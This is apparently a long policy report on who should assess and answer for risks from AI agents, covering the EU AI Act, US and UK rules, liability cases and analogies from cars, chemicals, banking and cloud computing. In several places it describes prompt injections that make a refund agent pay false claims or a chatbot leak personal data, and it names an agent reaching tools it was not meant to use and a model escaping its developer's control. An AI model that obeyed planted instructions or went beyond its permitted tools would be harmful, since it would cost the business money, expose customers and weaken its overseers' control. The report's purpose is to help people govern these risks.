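Developers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires them to test the model, including with simulated attacks, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the model secure. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four risks that signatories always assess:

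- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The Code's systemic risks overlap heavily with those in the developers' own frameworks. The Code brings some deployment context into the tests, because signatories agree to give the model tools and scaffolds like those they expect customers to use. But these tests measure systemic risks, so a better test of hacking ability would still not cover dishonest refund claims.

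### Who assesses high-risk uses?

The Act's strictest rules for AI systems apply to those it calls "high-risk". Some are safety components of products such as machinery. Others are stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, grading exams or judging whether someone can repay a loan. The system's provider, often an integrator, must run a risk management process that covers the intended use and foreseeable misuse, and must give deployers instructions that describe the system's accuracy and known risks.

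Article 26 requires the deployer to follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and representative enough. It must stop using the system and alert the provider if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions.

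These duties build on the provider's assessment. A deployer can follow every instruction without checking whether the provider made wrong assumptions about the deployer's staff or customers.

Article 27 comes closest to requiring deployers to assess risks independently. Before first use, some deployers must describe how they will use the system, who it will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. If the employer in the earlier recruitment example were an ordinary private company, it would not have to do this assessment, even though whether recruiters trust the tool too much depends on how the employer uses it.

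Even Article 27 allows some inheritance, since a deployer may, in similar cases, rely on an earlier assessment or on one the provider has carried out. This saves work for a council that buys the same benefits software as its neighbour. But the council has to judge for itself whether the two cases are similar, and it can do that only if it knows what the earlier assessment assumed.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. But the Slovenian regulator AKOS points out that providers of systems that interact directly with people got no extra time for their transparency duties.

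| Duty under the AI Act | Who owes it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Inform integrators about the model | Model developer | 2 August 2025 |
| Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system | System provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark generated content so that software can detect it, for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | System provider | 2 December 2026 |
| Manage the risks of a stand-alone high-risk system | System provider | 2 December 2027 |
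| Oversee and monitor such a system (Article 26) | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Assess its impact on fundamental rights (Article 27) | Some deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| Meet the rules for high-risk systems embedded in products | Provider and deployer | 2 August 2028 |

A deployer that starts using a recruitment tool today therefore has almost a year before the Act requires it to assign someone to oversee the tool. Some companies will also be unsure whether the rules will cover them. Paul Weiss notes that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

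### When does a customer become the provider?

A company can take on a provider's duties without training a model. Under Article 25, a deployer or integrator becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer that bought a general office assistant and set it up to rank job applicants would become the provider of a recruitment system and would have to run the risk management process itself.

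The original provider must help the new one with information and technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. If the supplier's terms include a sentence ruling this out, the employer could have to do the whole assessment with less help.

Fine-tuning follows a different rule, because it changes the model as well as the system. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat a company as the provider of a modified model only if the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Suppose the retailer fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on 10,000 old conversations of 1,000 tokens each. A common estimate of the computing needed is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens:

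6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ calculations

If the original training took 10²⁵ calculations, a third of that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or roughly 550,000 times as much as the retailer used. The retailer would therefore be far from counting as the model's provider. Yet Qi and colleagues found that even brief fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. The threshold spares small firms from documenting a model they did not create, but it depends on how much computing they used, not how far the model's behaviour changed. When fine-tuning below the threshold changes a model's behaviour, nobody has a duty under Article 53 to describe the change.

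Agents fit these categories less well than ordinary software. Srinivasan (2026) reports criticism that the split between providers and deployers leaves gaps when an agent behaves in ways its designers did not anticipate. For example, if the refund agent found an unexpected route to another tool, its purpose would not have changed and nobody would have modified it, so Article 25 would not shift any duty.

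### What do US states require?

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a framework for catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, a report that includes its intended uses and a summary of their risk assessments. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of the ways the law lists, such as a model helping with a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

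New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 put similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. An audit could show whether a developer followed its own framework, which would help anyone who relies on that framework. But none of the three laws requires a hospital or a shop to assess its own use of a model.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care, along with annual impact assessments. The state repealed the law before it took effect. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the replacement, SB 26-189, drops the duty of care and the annual assessments but still requires disclosure and record-keeping. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

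The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it. A rejected job applicant may gain more from an explanation than from an assessment that stays in the employer's files. But an explanation comes after the decision, so it can't stop a deployer from using a badly tested tool.

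Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that developers and deployers can't use a contract to shift responsibility for discrimination claims. This gives each a reason to check its own part of the system, even though the law no longer requires it to.

In *A view from DC*, an October 2026 column on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Zweifel-Keegan writes that federal consumer protection law applies to a company's AI agents as well as its staff. He contrasts this with criminal hacking law, which may not apply as broadly. The FTC's current chair, Andrew Ferguson, has been more cautious about holding developers responsible. In 2024, as a commissioner, he objected to penalising a company for making a general writing tool that other people could use to fake reviews.

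### What do UK regulators expect?

British guidance comes closest to the retailer's situation. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) that a business is responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, and the business may also have to compensate customers.

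One of the CMA's examples is an agent that processes refunds. The business should design the agent around customers' legal rights, such as the right to return faulty goods, and any promises the business has made, such as an extended returns period. Someone with suitable experience should regularly read the agent's exchanges with customers and check that its decisions reflect the type of request, the time limit and the amount due. If the agent repeatedly fails to apply the extended returns period, the business should quickly correct its prompts or workflow.

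The CMA also warns that a business may break the law if it doesn't check that its supplier has taken appropriate steps to train the agent. This is close to a warning against inherited threat models, although the retailer would still have to test for itself whether the agent applies the shop's own returns period.

The guidance explains existing law and does not create a separate offence of failing to assess an agent. It protects customers, so a retailer that refunded every dishonest claim would lose money but would not necessarily breach consumer law.

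The CMA works with the regulators for finance, data protection and communications in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents. In November the four regulators wrote to ministers about what they expect of firms that bring such agents to market. Their earlier discussion paper, published in March, treats model providers, system providers and deployers as separate roles. According to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, the paper also rejects the excuse that the agent was to blame, not the company. The regulators say the paper does not represent their policy, but the CMA's own guidance takes the same position.

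### Who pays when something goes wrong?

A business can be liable for compensation even if the law does not require it to carry out a risk assessment. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his flight. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. shyanming recounts in *Agency Is Not a Metaphor* that Air Canada described the chatbot as a separate entity responsible for its own statements.

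A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument in 2024 and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. It found the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims ruling, but reasonable care is a common legal test. A system card would be little help to a deployer that had to meet this test, because it can't show whether a chatbot states one airline's fare rules correctly.

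In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Google argued that users could check the answers for themselves, but the court treated the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities", according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026). Google trained the model and ran the service, so the case doesn't settle how to divide responsibility when two companies split those jobs.

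A supplier can also be sued. In July 2024 a US federal judge allowed a job applicant to pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which sells software that screens applicants, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling was preliminary and concerned a maker of hiring software, not a frontier developer. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

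#### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the link too difficult to prove, a court can presume it.

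Suppose a company builds a care robot on another company's model, and its arm breaks a resident's hip because the model failed to respond to a stop signal. The resident could claim from the robot's maker, and also from the model's developer if the model was a defective component. Either company might have to pay the full amount. The developer would have a defence if the defect came from the robot's design or from the maker's instructions. Records of who tested which combination of model and robot could therefore determine who ultimately pays.

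The care home would not be liable under the directive just for using the robot. A claim against the home would fall under national law, which usually requires proof of fault. The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, injury, and loss of private property or data, so a customer who loses $40 because an agent wrongly refused her refund can't claim under it.

#### What developers' contracts leave to the customer

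OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial terms in mid-2025 were similar. Both companies promised to defend paying business customers against claims that the service infringed someone's intellectual property, except where the claim arose because the customer had combined the service with other technology. Neither promised to cover an unjustified refund or a leaked address. Both declined to guarantee accuracy, left customers to judge whether an output suited their purpose, and capped most of their liability at about a year's fees.

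If the retailer paid $4,000 a year for API access and a leak of customer records cost it $100,000, such a cap would limit its claim against the developer to $4,000. That may be fair for a cheap service whose use the developer doesn't control. It also leaves most of the financial risk with the company that chose the tools and permissions. However, a contract can't remove the retailer's duties to the public. SCL's *When AI Acts* says of the CMA's guidance that a business can share risk with its supplier and still be liable to the regulator.

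#### Are developers liable enough?

Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that the law on AI agents still leaves essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers. Lee, in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, traces part of the problem to agency law, which covers cases where a person or company (the principal) has someone else act on its behalf. This fits the retailer, which gives the agent its task. But the developer has also shaped how the agent behaves, and Lee argues that agency law lacks the tools to analyse that role.

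In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) accepts that AI systems weaken the link between what people intend and what a system does, which complicates the law on compensation for harm. But according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, he holds that agents don't require a fundamental change in the law.

The two views conflict less over a case like the refund agent's, because existing law usually lets a customer who loses money claim from the retailer. The gap in existing law matters more when the fault lies in the model and the deployer can't pay, or when the harm is far larger than any deployer could cover. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, addresses the second kind of case and proposes three legal changes to hold AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

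The question has become more urgent in the United States because the White House wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt US law covers rogue agents at all. If it doesn't, a developer would have less financial reason to assess the risk from them.

### The refund agent under EU law

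If the retailer sells in the EU, it is both provider and deployer of the refund agent under the EU AI Act, because it built the system and uses it under its own name. It must make sure customers know they are dealing with AI, and it may have to mark the agent's text so that software can detect it. Refunds are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the Act does not require the retailer to run a risk management process or carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. Other EU laws fill some of these gaps.

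| Risk | What EU law provides | Who must assess it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The model helps someone make a weapon | Article 55 of the AI Act | The developer |
| The agent reveals another customer's address | Data protection law requires security that matches the risk | The retailer |
| The agent refuses a refund that the law guarantees | Consumer law gives the customer a claim against the retailer | Nobody |
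| The agent wrongly denies that a car seat is under recall | Product safety law requires sellers to notify the customers they can identify | Nobody has to test the agent's answers |
| A dishonest customer or a planted instruction obtains a refund | No duty to prevent the retailer's own loss | Nobody |
| A customer in distress gets no reply from a person | No specific rule | Nobody |

The retailer has its own reason to investigate dishonest claims, since it bears the loss, but wrongful refusals save it money. If the agent wrongly refused 500 refunds of $40 in a year, customers would lose $20,000. If only 5% of them insisted on their rights, the retailer would pay back $1,000 and keep the rest. Individual claims would then give it little reason to test for this mistake, although a regulator that noticed the pattern could impose a much larger penalty.

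The retailer could become subject to the Act's high-risk rules without changing the model. If it let the agent decide which customers can pay in instalments, the agent would be judging creditworthiness, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. From 2 December 2027, the retailer would have to manage the system's risks as its provider and assess the system's effect on customers' rights as its deployer.

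## How do other industries assess a part used in many products?

Long before AI models existed, suppliers sold parts without knowing their final use. A chip maker may not know which car its chip will go into, and a solvent maker can't visit every workshop that uses the solvent. Several industries deal with this through assumptions of use. These are written conditions under which a supplier's safety claim holds, and the buyer must check that they are met. The table compares four ways to divide the work between supplier and buyer.

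| Arrangement | What the supplier states | What the buyer checks | If the use falls outside the supplier's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car parts (ISO 26262) | The safety requirements and surroundings it assumed when designing the part | Whether the assumptions hold in the actual car | The companies change the car or the part and redo the affected safety work |
| Chemicals (EU's REACH regulation) | The conditions for using a hazardous substance safely | Whether its own use meets those conditions | The buyer must act, in some cases by making its own assessment |
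| Bank models (US guidance) | Design, intended use and test results, as far as the bank can get them | Whether the model works for the bank's own purpose | The bank considers further analysis and reviews its controls |
| Cloud computing (shared responsibility) | Which security tasks it carries out | Its own settings, accounts and data | No set procedure applies |

### Cars: parts built on assumptions

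ISO 26262 is an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. A carmaker normally starts with the whole vehicle, asks which failures could hurt someone, and works out what each part must do to prevent them. A supplier that wants to sell one part to several carmakers can't wait for this analysis, so the standard allows the supplier to develop the part as a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down the requirements it expects carmakers to set for the part, then designs and tests the part against them.

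For example, the supplier of a parking brake controller might assume that the car weighs at most 1,800 kg and parks on slopes of up to 20%. The carmaker must later check these assumptions. If its car weighs 2,300 kg, the brake has to hold about 28% more weight than the supplier assumed, and the supplier's evidence no longer supports the safety claim, even if the controller has no defect. The carmaker and supplier then work out what the mismatch affects and change the car, the part or both.

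McDermid and colleagues report that covering all the possible uses of a part is difficult in practice, and they consider it harder than analysing an actual design. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for electric cars. A carmaker could fit one motor to each wheel, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel. It could also drive only the rear wheels, with either one motor on the axle or one for each wheel. The effects of a failure depend on the layout. If a motor stops, a car with only one loses all its power, while a car with four can keep moving but may pull to one side. The supplier has to analyse every layout, whereas a carmaker only has to analyse the one it has chosen.

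The supplier's analysis can still save work overall, because many customers reuse it. Suppose each layout takes four weeks to analyse. The supplier needs 16 weeks for all four, but ten carmakers that each analysed their own layout would need 40 weeks in total. With 40 possible layouts and the same ten customers, the supplier would need 160 weeks and would analyse at least 30 layouts that none of the customers used. The arrangement works best when a part has many buyers and few uses, or when the supplier restricts its claim to a few uses and gives up the other customers.

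### Chemicals: a duty for unusual users

Under REACH, a company that makes or imports at least ten tonnes of a substance a year must assess its safety. If the substance has certain hazardous properties, the company must also write exposure scenarios. These describe the conditions that keep people and the environment safe, such as how long a worker handles the substance, at what concentration and with what ventilation. Suppliers attach the scenarios to the safety data sheet they send to "downstream users", the companies that use the substance in their own work.

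A furniture workshop might receive a scenario for a solvent that assumes four hours of use a day with an extractor fan, while its own staff use the solvent for seven hours. It has several options:

- It can change its process to fit the scenario.
- It can describe its use to the supplier in writing and ask the supplier to cover it.
- It can switch to another substance, or to a supplier whose scenario covers seven hours.
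- It can assess the use itself, in a chemical safety report under Article 37.

The workshop generally has a year to comply after receiving a data sheet with the substance's registration number. If it chooses to do its own assessment, it must also report the use to the European Chemicals Agency. A workshop that uses less than a tonne a year doesn't need a full report, but it must still identify and apply suitable safety measures. A supplier that can't support a use for health or environmental reasons must explain why in writing to the user and the agency.

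Users also have to pass information back up the supply chain. If the workshop finds that the recommended gloves dissolve in the solvent, it must tell the supplier, who can then correct the advice for everyone.

This system lets most users rely on the supplier's work, and only the unusual ones have to do their own. It depends on conditions that a small business can check, such as the number of hours a part has run or whether a fan is running. A developer could write an equally clear condition for a model, for example that its injection results hold only if software passes emails to the model as tool results. The retailer would find it much harder to check a condition such as "customers write clearly".

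### Banks: responsible for models they buy

Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, the chance that a borrower will default. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on managing the risk that such a model is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve's version is known as SR 11-7. A third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted the guidance in 2017.

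RiskSpan, a firm that checks models for banks, wrote in *Validating Vendor Models* that the same principles applied to models a bank bought as to those it built itself. GARP (2015), an association of risk professionals, lists what a bank should obtain from the vendor, including test results and an explanation of the model's components, design and intended use that lets the bank judge whether the model suits its own products and customers. A bank should also have a plan in case the vendor withdraws the model.

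Becker reported in *Black box blues* that banks under pressure from the Federal Reserve were asking vendors to open up their models, and that the vendors were refusing to varying degrees. Some banks feared they would miss the deadline for validating the models before the next stress tests. The guidance was addressed to banks, so it did not oblige vendors to disclose anything. A retailer that asked a frontier developer for unpublished test results could face the same problem, with far less bargaining power than a bank.

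#### What replaced SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026, the three regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. It keeps the principle most relevant to inherited threat models, which is that even a sound, accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it, and similar models can present different risks at different banks. The regulators accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods. They still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, have it validated, and monitor it in use.

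Under sound practice, a bank that bought a model to predict defaults on car loans and wanted to use it for mortgages would consider further analysis of the new use and its limitations, and would review its existing controls. Validation generally comes before first use. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validating it, but should then tell the people who rely on the model about its limitations and consider restricting its use.

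The new guidance is explicitly non-binding, and the regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for not following it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", although banks should still decide on suitable controls for them. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the general expectations for risk management at banks still apply. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, says the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use these systems.

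The essay *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed* cites SR 11-7 as though it were still in force, and argues that this kind of risk management "maps onto AI almost without translation". The exclusion weakens this popular comparison, because the regulators evidently thought the approach would need more than minor changes to cover the newest systems.

In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence" after a recent change in US government terminology. The OCC suggests basing controls on the consequences of failure and on how independently an agent acts, rather than on technical sophistication. A simple rules-based program that can start payments could therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only helps draft internal documents. By this reasoning, the refund agent would need tighter controls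 than a more powerful model the retailer used only to write product descriptions.

The OCC's framework sets no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), but it shows examiners what a careful bank might do. Before deploying an agent, and again after any material change, the bank might record the agent's intended and excluded uses, the data and systems it can reach, the actions it can take, and when a person must step in. The bank might also adapt the older principles to models that change quickly, give varying answers, or come from vendors who update them continuously.

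At the same time, regulators are relaxing their general guidance on suppliers. They proposed a new version in September 2026, and comments are open until 16 December. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that banks would still be liable for what their suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities. But a bank could decide that other factors make up for information that a new supplier can't share, and examiners would take account of the bank's "reasonable judgment". This would make it easier to buy from young technology companies, but it would also give banks less reason to insist on the evidence they need to check a supplier's assumptions.

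### Cloud computing: a line between two sets of tasks

A company that rents computers or storage from a cloud provider shares the work of securing them. *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed* summarises the usual rule: the provider secures the infrastructure "of" the cloud, and the customer secures what it puts "in" the cloud. The provider guards the buildings and maintains the hardware, while the customer chooses who can log in, what each account can do and which files are public.

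How responsibility is split between provider and customer depends on the product. A customer that rents a bare virtual server has to install security updates for the operating system. A customer that buys a finished email service leaves this to the provider, but still decides which employees have accounts and what they can read. Similarly, the retailer would have fewer technical tasks if it used a finished support agent than if it built one through the API, but it would still have to set the refund limit.

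The other three arrangements include some response when a use changes, but a cloud customer that switches from storing product photos to storing medical records may receive no prompt to reassess anything, even though the same settings could now expose patients' records. Other laws may require extra protection, but the shared-responsibility model only shows who was responsible for the task.

Customers do get these tasks wrong. In 2019, an attacker used a badly configured firewall at the bank Capital One to obtain temporary credentials for its Amazon cloud storage. The credentials had broad permissions, and the attacker copied data on about 106 million people in the United States and Canada. The OCC fined the bank $80 million in 2020, partly because the bank had not established an effective process for assessing risk before moving major systems to the cloud. In 2024, criminals used stolen passwords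 to enter customers' accounts at Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses data. The accounts they entered did not require a second proof of identity. Investigators notified about 165 organisations that they might be affected.

These cases don't show how often customers are to blame. The research firm Gartner said customers would be at fault in 99% of cloud security failures through 2025, but that was a forecast. Blaming the customer can also hide what the provider could have done. After the Capital One breach, Amazon introduced a way to issue temporary credentials that is harder to abuse. Since April 2023 it has also blocked public access to new storage by default, so a customer has to choose to expose files. Railway made a similar change when it gave API users 48 hours to undo a deletion. A supplier can sometimes prevent mistakes by thousands of customers with one better default, even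 when the customers are officially responsible for the task.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

#### There is no complete list of uses

McDermid and colleagues' motor had four layouts. If a supplier described AI deployments by only six properties with four options each, it would have 4⁶, or 4,096, combinations to consider. The OCC also notes that banks keep finding uses for AI that nobody had thought of. The approach used for car parts works poorly for AI because the supplier has to anticipate the uses its claim covers.

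REACH deals with new uses best, because the supplier's list doesn't have to be complete. Any use outside the stated conditions, even one the supplier never imagined, creates a duty for the user. For AI, the main difficulty would be stating the conditions precisely enough for the retailer to tell when its use falls outside them.

#### Models change often

An AI developer may replace a model within months, whereas a solvent stays the same chemical from year to year. McDermid and colleagues observe that traditional safety work focused on the decision to deploy a system and gave later updates less scrutiny. That approach works poorly for a model that changes after the retailer has approved it.

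The banking approach handles change best because it includes monitoring after approval, although full validation may be too slow. Suppose a bank takes eight weeks to validate a model and the vendor replaces the model every twelve weeks. If the bank had to switch at once, it would use an unvalidated model two-thirds of the time. The retailer could do a shorter check by running a fixed set of test emails through every new version before it goes live.

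#### Failures are hard to predict

Engineers often know how a physical part can fail. If a valve might stick, for example, they can trace what would happen next and add a second valve. McDermid and colleagues know of no comparable science for frontier AI. They mention safety targets of one dangerous failure in a million operations, or fewer. To demonstrate a rate of one in a million with 95% confidence by testing alone, a developer would need about three million trials that are representative of real use, with no failures.

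A second model may not provide the protection that a second valve does. McDermid and colleagues warn that models trained on the same data are likely to share limitations. If the retailer used one model to answer emails and a closely related model to check the answers, both might fail to detect the same false story.

Banks' "outcomes analysis" is the most useful method here because it doesn't require anyone to predict how a model will fail. A bank compares what a model predicted with what later happened. The retailer could do this by comparing refunds with the parcels that reached its warehouse. This comparison would miss customers who give up on valid claims, so the retailer would also have to read a sample of refusals.

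#### Some people want the system to fail

An attacker can adapt to a safeguard, for example by rewriting an email that failed, whereas a solvent stays the same when a workshop improves its ventilation. The car industry uses ISO 26262 for malfunctions and a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, for cyberattacks. Cloud security copes best with adversaries because it has always had to deal with them. Customers limit what each account can do, so a stolen password gives access to less, and the provider can spot an attack that appears across many customers at once.

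But responsibility is harder to divide between supplier and customer for an AI agent. A successful prompt injection involves both the developer's model and the retailer's refund tool, so each company could truthfully blame the other. Someone therefore has to test the model and the tool together.

Small companies may lack the people to do it. *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed* puts security staffing at roughly 1 to 1.5 people per hundred employees. At that ratio, a retailer with 40 employees would have about half a person for all its security work, and would need tests that someone else had already written. The paper adds that a team skilled at protecting networks may be unable to judge whether a medical model disadvantages some patients.

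## How should the assessment be divided?

Someone has to test the model and the refund tool together, but the developer, the integrator and the deployer each have reasons to leave it to another company. One view assigns most of the work to deployers, another to developers, and a third to integrators whose products add dangerous abilities. A fourth splits the work and has each party write down what it assumes about the others. The choice depends on who can know about a risk, who can reduce it most cheaply, and who will do the work if nobody volunteers.

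### The case for deployers

Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) treats accidents as failures to control how the parts of a system interact, rather than as chains of component failures. If that is right, nobody can finish a safety assessment before release, because the interactions don't exist yet. The refund agent's risks arise from the combination of a particular email, a particular order record and a busy employee, which only the retailer is in a position to observe.

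A deployer can also notice changes that no outsider would. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial accidents, argued in 1997 that organisations under pressure to save money and effort drift towards the edge of what is safe, usually without anyone deciding to. Suppose the retailer's staff fall behind before Christmas, and a manager raises the limit for refunds without approval from $50 to $200. The model hasn't changed, so its developer has no reason to reassess it, but a single bad refund can now cost four times as much.

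Many deployers lack the means to do this work. Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, points out that the EU's AI Act puts a multinational with its own lawyers and audit procedures in the same risk class as a small recruitment platform with an off-the-shelf tool. He wants regulators to examine the deploying institution, including its incentives and its capacity to handle problems. Incentives may be a harder problem than capacity. Wrongful refusals save the retailer money, so it may look much harder for dishonest customers than for mistakes that hurt honest ones.

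### The case for developers

Developers have the model, the specialists and the money, and their improvements reach every customer, including those who would never have run a test. They can also do some work that no shop can. A developer can compare attacks across thousands of customers and study the internal activity of a model whose weights it keeps private. It can also test whether the model will help with weapons, where one failure could kill so many people that it would be unacceptable to wait and learn from experience.

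Developers could do much more than they do now without knowing every deployment. Most of a developer's customers probably use one of a few dozen common designs, such as a support agent with access to orders and refunds. The developer could build a standard version of each, attack it, and publish the results with the settings it used. A retailer with a similar agent would then start with much better evidence than a general prompt injection score.

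But the standard agent would have a standard refund limit and standard customers. The developer could report that the agent pays 2% of false claims in testing, while the retailer's rate depends on whether its agent can see the warehouse's records.

### The case for integrators

Goemans and colleagues would give extra duties to integrators whose systems are significantly more capable than the models they are built on. These companies would run their own evaluations and add their own safeguards, much as developers do, especially if they build systems for coding, AI research or cybersecurity. Most businesses would not have these duties. Goemans and colleagues doubt that it is useful or feasible to ask makers of language-learning apps or customer service agents for frontier safety work beyond what the law already requires.

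They accept that finding the right integrators among so many is hard. The rule is also partly circular, since an integrator may only find out that its product is much more capable than the base model by running the tests the rule would require. A regulator could instead choose integrators by their product's purpose, starting with every company that sells an agent for finding security flaws. This would miss a general-purpose agent that turned out to be good at hacking.

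Developers could help by watching agent leaderboards and public code for new techniques, as Goemans and colleagues suggest, but this works only for integrators that publish their results. Registration would make companies easier to find. Stricter entry requirements, such as licences, could protect established firms from competition.

The proposal works for dangerous capabilities but does little for the retailer. The retailer's refund agent adds no new ability to hack or build weapons, so the proposal wouldn't require anyone to test the agent for anything else.

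### Shared assessment through written assumptions

Two frameworks from May 2026 divide the work among several parties. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), holds deployers accountable for what their agents do. It tells them to agree with suppliers, preferably in a contract, on who handles security, performance and data protection. If a supplier discloses too little, the deployer can choose another supplier or give the agent a narrower job. A small buyer can narrow the job without anyone's agreement. For example, if the retailer can't find out how well a model protects addresses, it can stop the agent from seeing them.

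The drug company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, restricts its vendors' agents to the setting the vendors assumed when testing them. By default, each agent can work only within its vendor's software, because the vendor has tested it there but perhaps not across other companies' systems.

In another case study, Dayos, a company that automates office work, sorted an agent's tasks by scoring each type of IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

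| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Diagnosing failed connections between systems | Propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, live software releases | Nothing |

Dayos counts everything in the first row as fully reversible. Staff can change a password back, but if the agent reset it for an impostor, nobody can retrieve the files the impostor copied in the meantime. The retailer should therefore ask whether it can undo the consequences of an action as well as the action itself.

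CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) comes from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. It splits an AI system into five layers (business use, information, application, platform and model) and gives each component exactly one accountable party. In its main example, a prompt injection makes a customer service chatbot reveal personal data:

- The model's developer answers for how easily the model gives in to injections, and for documenting known weaknesses.
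- The platform's operator answers for keeping each customer's system separate.
- The application's builder answers for checks on inputs and limits on data access.
- The deployer answers for deciding which data the chatbot may reach, and for responding to the incident.

The retailer built its agent and uses it, so it holds the last two jobs. Dividing the jobs this way helps decide who repairs what after a leak, but it helps less with preventing one. The developer could report a low injection rate, and the retailer could confirm that its refund tool rejects large sums, without anyone having sent a hostile email to the finished agent to test it.

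The rule of one accountable party also does not hold for the most autonomous agents, where it matters most, because CoSAI itself has the agent platform and the application's builder share accountability. It would help to add a simple rule that whoever connects two parts must test the connection. For the refund agent, the retailer would do that testing.

### Who can know the risk?

In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, the US military used Maven, a Palantir targeting system that reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision.

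His answer shows how little a developer may know about an important use of its model, though it doesn't establish whether Claude contributed to the strike. No test of Claude alone could reveal whether a military's information about a particular building was current. But a classified system is an extreme example, since developers can see far more of what ordinary customers do.

#### Customer privacy

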